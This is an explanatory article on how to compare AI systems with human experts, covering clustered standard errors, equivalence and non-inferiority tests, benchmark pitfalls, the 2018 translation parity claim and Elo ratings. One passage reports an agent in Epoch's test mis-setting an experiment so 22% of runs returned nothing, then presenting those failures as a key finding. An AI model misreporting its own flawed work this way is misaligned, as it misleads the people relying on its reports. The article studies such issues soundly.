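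Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted the set to represent their field. But they also required answers that are easy to verify and hard to guess, which favors AI. In physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after someone has built a theory, found a good question to ask about it and turned that question into mathematics. In the team's experience, current agents are weaker at those earlier steps and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is therefore strong evidence that it can do the calculations, but the test doesn't measure how well it chooses them.

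### Testing AI on an organisation's own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?*, from the research group Epoch AI, instead proposed taking tasks that people do regularly at work and checking repeatedly how well AI does them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extends this to more of the organisation's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and the evaluators marked the output by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

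The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. But Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a report could earn many marks on a checklist even though its main conclusion is wrong.

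The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. That fits with the near-perfect physics score, since benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's test covers only one small research organisation, whose work is hardly typical of office jobs. Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it keeps the test useful for tracking what AI still can't do, but the 65% therefore leaves out a task that AI can usually do. An estimate of the share of the job AI can do would need to include it.

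### Where the uncertainty comes from

A human baseline varies with the people who take the test, the items, and the combination of the two, since one lawyer may be good at leases and another at software licences. Suppose 20 lawyers each review 20 different contracts, 400 in all. They average 80%, and their underlying abilities have a standard deviation of 6 points. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, but it doesn't account for the tendency of answers from the same lawyer to be good or bad together.

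To correct for this, statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error). With $m$ answers from each person it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from differences between people. For the lawyers that share is $0.06^2/(0.8 \times 0.2)$, or 0.0225, and the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.0225$, or about 1.43. The standard error rises by the square root of 1.43, from 2.0 to 2.4 points. The 400 reviews are worth about 280 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the system's two-point lead widens from between −3.4 and +7.4 to between −4.0 and +8.0.

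Fewer lawyers would make this much worse, even with the same number of reviews:

| Who reads what (invented; 400 reviews each time) | Standard error of the human mean |
|---|---|
| 400 lawyers, one contract each | 2.0 points |
| 20 lawyers, 20 different contracts each | 2.4 points |
| 5 lawyers, 80 different contracts each | 3.3 points |
| 1 lawyer, all 400 contracts | 6.3 points |
| 20 lawyers, all reading the same 20 contracts | 5.0 points |

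The last row needs a fuller formula, because everybody's score now depends on the same few contracts. For $n_p$ people who all answer the same $n_i$ items,

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{pi}^2}{n_p n_i}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation between people and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation between items. The last term combines chance with differences in which items each person finds hard, and evaluators can't separate the two unless the same person answers the same item twice. The table assumes that contracts differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 20 points, as they would if lawyers always got half of the contracts right and had a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. The three terms are then 36/20, 400/20 and 1,164/400 in squared points, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 contracts.

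The middle term belongs in the sum only if the claim extends to contracts outside the test, as most claims of human equivalence do. Evaluators must then treat the 20 contracts as a random sample, and the standard error is 5.0 points. If the company says only how lawyers do on those 20 contracts, the contracts are fixed, the term drops out and the standard error is 2.2 points. Subtracting the scores contract by contract doesn't remove the uncertainty from sampling contracts, because the gap between the system and the lawyers also varies from one contract to the next.

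Items can cluster too. In TheoPhysEval, GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues trace most of this gap to a set of linked problems. The agent with web access made a sign error early in the set and carried it through, so its wrong answers there are closer to one mistake than to several.

Repeated runs of an AI system take the place of testing several people. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once under each condition, to save time and money. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. If a third of the variance in the contract system's answers came from randomness between runs, 16 runs would lower its standard error from 1.9 to 1.6 points, and more runs would barely reduce it further.

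Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, gave seven open models eight kinds of task in the original wording and in many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points and in no consistent direction. The models had at most seven billion parameters, so today's best are probably less sensitive to wording, though Jo and Wilson found some of the same bias in the much larger GPT-4.1. They propose a clustered bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, keeps all the rewordings of each question together, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the scores reflects both the choice of questions and their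 wording.

An instruction that appears before every item needs separate treatment because its wording can affect every result. If an unlucky phrase lowers the contract system's score by three points, testing 4,000 contracts instead of 400 would not reveal the problem. The company avoids this by limiting its claim to the system "with its standard instructions". To make a claim about what the underlying model can do, it would need to test several sets of instructions.

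### Time, tools and attempts

The time limit can determine whether people or AI systems score higher. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues at METR gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster. With a total of two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time.

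That result is for agents from 2024. Most problems in TheoPhysEval had an eight-hour limit, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them, so having a day to work no longer gives people an advantage on well-defined calculations. Epoch's pilot experiment shows that agents can still fail at research that is less clearly specified. Since the ranking of people and agents can change with the budget, evaluators should report scores at several budgets.

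Equal time is also only one way to make the comparison fair; another is equal cost. GPT-6 Astra's run with web access cost $116 for all 50 problems, or $2.33 each, which would pay for a few minutes of a physicist's time. People given that budget would score near zero, so we would learn little from the comparison. For a buyer, the useful comparison is between the system as it would run in practice and people working as they normally do, with the cost of each stated next to the score.

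The same applies to tools. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, because it had apparently memorised much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues say that a person could not attempt one of the problems without looking up the paper that explains its notation. Taking the web away from both sides would treat them identically but handicap the physicists far more than the model.

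Allowing several attempts can inflate the score of whichever side gets them. A system that is right 82% of the time would get at least one right answer in two tries on 97% of contracts, if its mistakes were independent. This helps the customer only if somebody can tell which answer is right. In RE-Bench, a program scored each solution, so keeping the best attempt was reasonable. A contract review has no such score, so a lawyer would have to read both versions.

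### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the puzzle benchmark, shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. Each item is a small game with no instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Players score higher when they need fewer actions relative to a human baseline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

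Memory accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar rise for GPT-6 Astra in September, from 62.7% to 99.9%, at a lower total cost.

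ARC Prize publishes both kinds of result. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets each model choose what to write down, which suits comparisons between models. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize points out that a third setup, in which the model can write and run its own programs, goes beyond what the human players had. The choice of setup also affects how models rank. Claude Fable 5.2, at about 80%, leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72% in ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't separate the setups.

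A score of 100% in this comparison is a higher standard than the average human player reaches. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ten members of the public tried each game and that the baseline for a level comes from the middle performer among those who completed it, which excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If that holds for the other games, GPT-6.2 Astra beats the average tester even on the standard setup.

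### Errors in the answer key

If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores 95%. This cap matters most near the top of the scale, where a system can seem to have stopped improving because its remaining "mistakes" are errors in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions. With 50 problems, each correction raised its score by two percentage points. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade answers on leading physics benchmarks and also found faulty evaluations, with the best models scoring close to the maximum.

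Rechecking only the answers marked wrong introduces its own bias, because wrong answers that match a mistaken key still count as right. This hardly matters in TheoPhysEval, where the answers are long numbers that nobody would guess by chance. On a multiple-choice test it could inflate the score noticeably, so evaluators should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

A faulty key can also favour people, especially if people like them wrote it. Suppose 20 of the 400 invented contracts have a wrong official answer because of a common misreading of the law. The average lawyer shares the misreading on 15 of them, and the system gets all 20 right. Scored with the faulty key, the system trails by 15 on those contracts when it should lead by 15. Correcting the key would increase the system's overall lead by 7.5 percentage points, nearly four times the lead originally reported.

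Some test items have no factually correct answer because they ask for a judgment on which people differ. In the study by Ying and colleagues, participants agreed with the official answers about 70% of the time, so the human baseline on those items is about 70% by definition. For such items, evaluators could compare the model's answers with the full distribution of human answers instead of with a single official answer.

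### Contamination

An AI system may have met the test items, with their answers, during training. If it has memorised a share $c$ of the items and gets a share $p$ of the others right, its score is

$$c + (1-c)p$$

If the system had memorised 40 of the 400 invented contracts, a score of 82% would mean that it got only 80% of the other 360 right, and its lead over the lawyers would disappear. The usual protection is to keep the test private, as ARC Prize does with some of its puzzles. Even unpublished items are not completely safe. Some of the physicists in TheoPhysEval had used AI tools to help solve their problems, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that problems leaked that way.

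Remembering the literature is different from remembering the answers to the test. A model that has memorised the standard formulas will use them on new problems, as a physicist does, but a memorised answer helps only with the question it belongs to.

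## Testing for equivalence instead of for a difference

Once the invented company has chosen its lawyers and contracts, it needs a rule for deciding whether the results show a match. One common rule is to test for a difference and report parity if the test finds none. Under this rule, the company is more likely to report parity if its test is small, because small tests are more likely to miss a real difference.

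Suppose the company tests only 50 contracts. Only the system is right on six of them, only the lawyer is right on five, and on the other 39 they are both right or both wrong. The system scores two points higher, and a test for a difference gives a p-value of about 0.76, so the company announces that its system matches lawyers. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 13 points. With so few contracts, the system could still be much worse than lawyers or much better.

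### What each test has to rule out

An equivalence test instead assumes that the gap is large and rejects that assumption only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Let $D$ be the true difference (system minus lawyers) across all contracts in the task population, and let $\Delta$ be the margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | $D \le 0$ | The system is better than people |
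| Non-inferiority | $D \le -\Delta$ | The system is less than $\Delta$ worse than people |
| Equivalence | $D \le -\Delta$ or $D \ge \Delta$ | The difference is smaller than $\Delta$ in both directions |

The usual equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, or TOST, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing drugs. One checks whether the data rule out a deficit of $\Delta$ or more, and the other whether they rule out a lead of $\Delta$ or more. With an observed difference $d$ and its standard error $SE$, the two statistics are

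$$z_{low} = \frac{d+\Delta}{SE} \qquad z_{high} = \frac{\Delta-d}{SE}$$

Both statistics have to exceed 1.645, a value that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 5% of the time. The threshold is slightly higher for small samples. Each statistic has its own p-value, and evaluators report the larger one.

The same test is easier to do with a confidence interval. TOST at the 5% level succeeds when the 90% interval, $d \pm 1.645 \times SE$, lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ (*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, 2026). The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end, one end for each test. Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of a false claim above 5%, since both have to succeed and the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once. For non-inferiority, only the lower end of the interval matters. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations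 in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval for both kinds of claim, which is stricter and needs more data.

### A five-point margin on 400 contracts

In the full test, the system alone is right on 48 contracts and the lawyer alone on 40. Both are right on 280 and both wrong on 32, which gives the familiar 82% and 80%. Only the 88 contracts on which they differ affect the gap between them. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, 48 and 40, and $n$ is the number of contracts, the paired standard error is

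$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

This comes to 2.3 points. The 90% interval for the two-point lead is about −1.9 to 5.9. Its lower end is above −5, so the system is non-inferior with a five-point margin. The test doesn't show equivalence, because the upper end is above 5, although it comes fairly close (the TOST p-value is 0.10). It doesn't show superiority either, because the interval includes zero. The company had promised to use a 95% interval, which runs from −2.6 to 6.6 and also supports its claim that the system is at most five points worse than lawyers.

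The calculation so far does not account for differences between lawyers. If 20 lawyers each read 20 of the contracts, and their abilities vary as much as in the earlier example, the standard error rises to about 2.7 points, but the conclusion stays the same.

| Invented test, two-point lead each time | 90% interval | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | Superior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 contracts (6 against 5) | −9 to 13 | not shown | not shown | not shown |
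| 400 contracts (48 against 40) | −1.9 to 5.9 | yes | not shown | not shown |
| 400 contracts, with variation between lawyers | −2.4 to 6.4 | yes | not shown | not shown |
| 10,000 contracts (1,200 against 1,000) | 1.2 to 2.8 | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, the system is both better than the lawyers and equivalent to them, because its lead is real but too small to matter by the company's own standard. With a very large test, almost any two test-takers will differ significantly, so a statistical test for a difference eventually rejects parity even when the gap is trivial.

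The company could have worked out beforehand how many contracts it needed. The power of a test is its chance of success when the claim is true. If the system and the lawyers disagree on 22% of contracts, as they do here, an 80% chance of success takes roughly these numbers:

| Claim, with a five-point margin | If the true difference is zero | If the system is truly two points better |
|---|---|---|
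| Non-inferiority | 540 contracts | 280 |
| Equivalence | 750 | 1,500 |
| Superiority | impossible | 4,300 |

With 400 contracts, a system exactly as good as the lawyers would have had only a 37% chance of passing the equivalence test. With fewer than about 240, it could not have passed, because the interval would have been wider than the distance between the margins. These figures leave out the variation between lawyers, which only testing more lawyers can reduce.

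### Where the margin comes from

The conclusion in this example depends heavily on the five-point margin, so the margin needs a justification. The best one is the cost of being wrong. Suppose that switching to the system saves $250 a contract and that a wrong review costs the client $5,000 on average (both figures are invented). The saving then pays for 250/5,000 = 0.05 extra errors per contract, which is a margin of five points.

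That argument sets a limit in one direction only. The client has no reason to object if the system is better than lawyers, so non-inferiority is usually the right test for a buyer. Equivalence is the right test when exceeding the human result would also be a fault. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* discusses such a case. Researchers use language models to predict how people will respond to an intervention, and overestimating the effect is as bad as underestimating it.

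The margin also has to suit the level of human performance. If lawyers score 80%, a five-point margin allows the AI an error rate of up to 25%, compared with their 20%. If they score 98%, the same margin allows it up to 7%, compared with their 2%, which few clients would call a match.

When nobody knows how much harm an error does, evaluators often borrow a margin from earlier work. *CrownGen* (2025), which compares AI-assisted with manual design of dental crowns, set its margin at 5% of the rating scale because trials of dental restorations commonly allow 10 to 15 points. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its choice with a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. That trial's margin was eight percentage points, and it found a difference of 0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. Following precedent prevents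 evaluators from picking whatever margin is convenient, but it isn't obvious what margin in contract review would correspond to eight points of treatment outcome.

Others derive the margin from the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is small relative to the noise, but a reader might still care about a difference of that size. The paper also reports results for margins of five and seven points, so that readers who disagree can apply their own. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses a margin of ten points on 40 tasks and acknowledges that its archived materials contain no outside rationale for the figure.

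The margin has to be public before the results are, whatever its source. Any finite interval fits inside some margin, so a company that sees an interval of −1.9 to 5.9 could otherwise announce a margin of six points and declare equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data, but calls them "exclusion bounds", meaning the size of effect that the data rule out. The contract company could also say that its test rules out a gap of six points or more. This would be true and useful, and customers could judge for themselves whether six points is small.

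Each new release of the system should also be compared with human performance, not just with the previous release. If each release only has to be non-inferior to the one before, with a five-point margin, performance could fall by almost 20 points over four releases even if every release passes its test.

### The translation parity claim of 2018

Poor measurement makes an equivalence test easier to pass. Suppose the system makes errors on 28% of contracts and lawyers on 20%, but careless markers miss half of each group's errors. The measured error rates are then 14% and 10%, so the gap shrinks from eight points to four, which is inside the margin. Testing more contracts would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A well-known claim about machine translation was based on similarly poor measurement, as well as the wrong decision rule.

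In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached human parity. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. The best version of the system averaged 69.0 and the professional human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings each.

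That definition gave unstable results in Hassan and colleagues' own data. Their test also included Google Translate output that people had corrected. In the second of three rounds of rating the same sentences, its scores did not differ significantly from the professional translation's, so the two were at parity by that definition. When they pooled all three rounds, the professional translation scored significantly higher.

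The Microsoft system might well have passed an equivalence test. After adjustment for each rater's habits, the gap was 0.017 standard deviations. If all the ratings had been independent, the 90% interval for the gap would have been about −0.04 to 0.07, but the true uncertainty was larger because mostly the same people rated the same sentences three times. The more serious question was whether crowd workers reading isolated sentences could see the differences that matter.

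Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested that on the same translations. They showed professional translators the human and machine versions side by side and asked which was better, with ties allowed. Four translators judged accuracy of meaning, on single sentences and on whole articles. On sentences, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 judgments that were not ties, which is not significantly different from half. On whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, which is significantly more than half. The shift from 46% to 58% is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the judgments as independent. This direct comparison is needed because a significant result in one condition and a nonsignificant result in another don't by themselves show that the conditions differ.

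The articles also show why context matters. In one six-sentence story, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car". The machine, which translated one sentence at a time, gave it three names, including "Twitter Move Car", each of which might pass in a sentence on its own. Four other translators judged fluency from the English alone and clearly preferred the human version for both sentences (106 of 172) and articles (99 of 143).

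*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found another weakness in the test set. Half of its "Chinese" sentences were translations from English, made for an annual translation competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences, which they saw in their original order with the neighbouring sentences visible. Toral and colleagues converted the resulting 6,675 pairwise judgments into scores with TrueSkill, a rating model.

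On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences first written in English, Microsoft's scored higher, 1.06 against 0.77, but the difference was not significant. The result also depended on the raters' expertise. On the Chinese originals, the professionals rated the human translation well above Microsoft's, at 2.25 against 1.20, while the researchers' scores of 1.32 and 0.94 were not significantly different. If only the researchers had rated the translations, the result would again have counted as parity under Hassan and colleagues' definition.

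The re-tests used small groups, eight translators and five evaluators, and the raters in both often disagreed with one another. But both re-tests favored the human translations, and Toral and colleagues also found a human lead in Microsoft's original ratings when they kept only the texts first written in Chinese. The parity claim was probably wrong for that system. This conclusion doesn't apply to today's systems, which are far more capable and can read a whole article before translating it.

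### Non-inferiority to the best reverse engineers

More recent work uses better decision rules. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people at software reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its compiled form. Nine models attempted two challenges five times each. A grading model checked each report against seven points that a full understanding would include, and agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of a sample of answers.

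The human scores came from an earlier study of 48 people. For each challenge, Doria and colleagues used the ten people who had gained the most points per unit of time as the reference population. They then tested whether each agent was less than one point worse than these ten, ignoring time. They chose one point because it is a single item on the list and even strong analysts sometimes miss one.

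GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both challenges after correction for 18 tests. On the first challenge, they averaged between 6.6 and 6.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the top ten people. On the second, they averaged between 6.0 and 6.2, compared with 5.5 for the people. The frontier group, made up of three models including the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed only on the second challenge. On the first, it trailed the people by 1.5 points, and the lower confidence limit for the difference was −2.21. This is consistent with the individual results because a group's average can fall short even when its best models pass.

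One point is a generous margin for this reference group. The ten people averaged 6.7 on the first challenge with a standard deviation of 0.5, which implies that seven scored full marks and three scored six. An agent that averaged 5.8 would be within the margin despite scoring lower than every person. The three successful agents scored well above that, so their result depends little on the exact margin. The result is still specific to the two challenges, because repeating them five times doesn't show how an agent would do on a third.

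Doria and colleagues use TOST for a separate purpose, to support claims that an agent's performance stays the same when it gets a different view of the program. They require the change to be within one point in either direction. When the frontier models received the original source code on the first challenge, their average rose by 1.07 points, which was not significant after correction. That result is little evidence that performance stayed the same, because the rise was larger than the margin and five runs per model were too few to settle the question.

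### When the experts disagree

All these tests require a score, but some tasks have no answer key. For example, doctors who look for seizures in recordings of newborns' brain activity often disagree about where a seizure starts or whether there is one. Evaluators can still replace one expert on a panel with the AI system and measure whether the panel's agreement falls.

The usual measure is a kappa statistic, which corrects agreement for chance:

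$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction is large when seizures are rare. If two doctors each mark 2% of a recording at random, they agree on 96% of it, so an observed agreement of 99% gives a kappa of only 0.74. Fleiss' kappa extends the method to three or more raters.

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, examined several versions of this replacement test. An earlier one passed an AI system if the 95% interval for the change in agreement included zero for at least one of the replaced experts. That is the no-difference rule again, and a study with fewer babies would find it easier to pass. Kljajic and colleagues turned it into a non-inferiority test:

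1. Calculate the experts' kappa on many bootstrap resamples of the data. The margin is the distance from the mean down to the 2.5th percentile.
2. In each resample, replace each expert in turn by the AI system and average the changes in kappa.
3. The system passes if the 5th percentile of these average changes is above minus the margin.

A simulation of 116 datasets, each with 30 raters, compared how well the tests separate experts from non-experts. In each dataset, between one and 29 raters were experts, and the rest marked too much, marked too little or made errors in no consistent direction. A good test should pass the experts and fail the others. The accuracies in the table give more weight to datasets with more experts, and the ranges cover different seizure frequencies and kinds of rater.

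| What the AI system must do to pass | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preserve the panel's average agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.96–0.99 |
| The same, with another agreement measure (Gwet's AC1) | 0.80–0.99 |
| Pass when it replaces a majority of the experts, one at a time | 0.85–0.93 |
| Agree with the majority vote about as well as experts agree with each other | 0.84–0.88 |
| Pass when it replaces any of the experts, without exception | 0.73–0.82 |
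| Score within the range of differences between pairs of experts | 0.66–0.69 |
| Pass when it replaces at least one expert | 0.66 |
| Nothing: every rater passes | 0.66 |

A claim of "expert-level" seizure detection can therefore mean almost nothing if it rests on one of the lenient tests, since a single poor rater on the panel may be enough for the system to pass. On real recordings, the result for a detector published in 2019 depended on the test. It failed the average-kappa test, with a 5th percentile of −0.176 against a required −0.077. It passed a test that compared its agreement with the majority vote to the agreement among experts, and an earlier validation study using another criterion had reported it to be non-inferior.

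The margin in the winning test measures how uncertain the experts' kappa is, so it shrinks as the study grows, as does any margin set in standard errors. A margin based on the harm from missed seizures would not shrink this way, but Kljajic and colleagues leave clinical consequences for later work.

### The alternative annotator test

The same question comes up whenever researchers want a language model to label data in place of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with each human annotator separately, using the remaining annotators as the standard.

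Suppose three senior lawyers and an AI system label the same 100 clauses as risky or safe. The test compares the system with the first lawyer by how many of the other two lawyers agree with each one's label on each clause. Say the system gets more agreement on 10 clauses, the first lawyer gets more on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the system is at least as good as the lawyer on 85% of the clauses, and she is at least as good as the system on 90%. Calderon and colleagues call these shares advantage probabilities.

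The lawyer's lead is five points, and the test then checks whether the data rule out a lead of $\varepsilon$ or more. This margin reflects how much cheaper the AI system is. With a mean lead $\bar d$, a standard deviation $s$ of the clause-by-clause differences and $n$ clauses, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, $s$ is 0.5, so with the expert margin $t$ is (0.05 − 0.2)/0.05 = −3, and the system beats this lawyer after allowing for cost. With the crowd-worker margin, $t$ is −1 and it does not. The evaluator repeats the comparison for the other two lawyers and corrects the p-values for multiple testing. The system passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

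The expert margin is so large that a system can pass even if the experts would agree better with their colleagues on up to 20 more clauses in every hundred than the system does. Experts are expensive, so this can be a reasonable trade-off for someone labelling a million clauses, but "passed against experts" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The system is also judged against the other annotators' opinions. Calderon and colleagues prove that for such labels the ideal annotator always gives the majority's answer, so a system that noticed a risk all three lawyers had missed would score lower for it.

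They tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results could differ within a dataset. On skin lesion images, all the models tested passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape. Between 50 and 100 items were often enough with the expert margin, and 100 to 150 with the crowd-worker margin.

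The test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Over many resamples, it draws three human labels for each item, regardless of who gave them, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates the agreement. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement may fall by up to 0.04 when the model's label is included. Unlike the margin in the seizure study, this one doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

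A margin that grows with disagreement can become too wide. If human agreement is only 0.05, replacing one of three labels with a random one lowers agreement to about 0.02, a drop well within a margin of 0.095. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random labels can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With each model's best prompting technique, 47% of the combinations of model and dataset passed the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets. One set of images also had official labels, so the accuracy of models and human annotators could be measured against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, but it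 comes from a task that people get right 94% of the time.

### Turing-like tests

Another way to test without an answer key is to have judges try to tell people from machines. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues did this in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), the final version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks: captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation, estimating colours, naming objects and predicting where people look. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell which responses came from people.

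If a judge sees one human and one machine response and can't tell them apart, she picks the machine as the human half of the time. An equivalence test can check whether the rate is within a chosen margin of 50%. With a margin of five points, the test needs about 860 independent judgments for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. GPT-4.5, which interrogators took for the human in 73% of games in the UC San Diego study, would fail with any margin below 23 points because they chose it too often. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from 50%, but that doesn't show equivalence. If it came from 100 games, the 90% confidence interval would run from 48% to 64%.

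Judges who pay no attention also pick the machine half of the time, so a system can pass a Turing-like test because the judging is poor, as may have happened with the sentence-by-sentence translation ratings. Attentive judges can also mark a system down for naming more objects in a photograph than a person would, but in a replacement test a label counts against the system only where the other annotators disagree with it.

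## Rating people and AI systems by head-to-head results

When judges compare two pieces of work, the result is a win, a loss or a tie, as in a game. Chess and competitive programming had rating scales for such results long before anyone used them to rate AI systems.

### From odds to ratings

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most common rating model in 1952. It gives each player a strength $s$, which is a positive number, and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths. The probability that A wins is then

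$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

The model implies that odds multiply, which evaluators can check. If A wins two games for every one that B wins, and B wins three for every one that C wins, then A should win six for every one that C wins, or about 86% of their games. The model predicts this even if A and C have never played each other.

The Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, expresses strength as a rating $R$, with $s = 10^{R/400}$. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $s_A$ gives

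$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. This is the logistic curve again, with $x$ equal to the rating difference divided by 174. (Item response theory applies the same curve to a contest between a person and an item.)

On this scale, an AI system matches a group of people if its expected score against them is 50%. Testing this requires a margin, such as an expected score between 45% and 55%, which corresponds to a rating difference of at most 35 points.

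Chess federations update ratings as results come in:

$$R_{new} = R_{old} + K(S-E)$$

Here $S$ is the actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), $E$ is the expected score from the formula, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. With $K = 20$, beating an equal opponent earns 10 points, and beating someone 200 points higher earns 15. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits people because their ability changes. A given release of an AI system doesn't change, so evaluators usually take all its games together and find the ratings that make the results most likely.

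A draw counts as half a win, so 40 wins, 40 draws and 20 losses give the same rating as 60 wins and 40 losses.

### Sixty wins in a hundred games

Suppose an AI system wins 60 of 100 games, without draws, against a player with a rating of 2000 (an invented example). Solving the Elo formula for the system's rating gives

$$R = 2000 + 400\log_{10}\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 2070$$

The standard error in rating points is

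$$SE = \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With $n = 100$ and $p = 0.6$, this is about 35, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2001 to 2140. With the same total score but 40 draws, the interval would have been narrower, about 2017 to 2124.

Both intervals treat the opponent's rating as exact. If that rating has a standard error of 30 points, the first interval widens to between 1979 and 2161. The system's place among all rated players becomes less certain, but its lead over this opponent does not, because that depends only on the games between them. Playing 100 different people once each would give better evidence of how the system compares with people in general.

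### The link between people and machines

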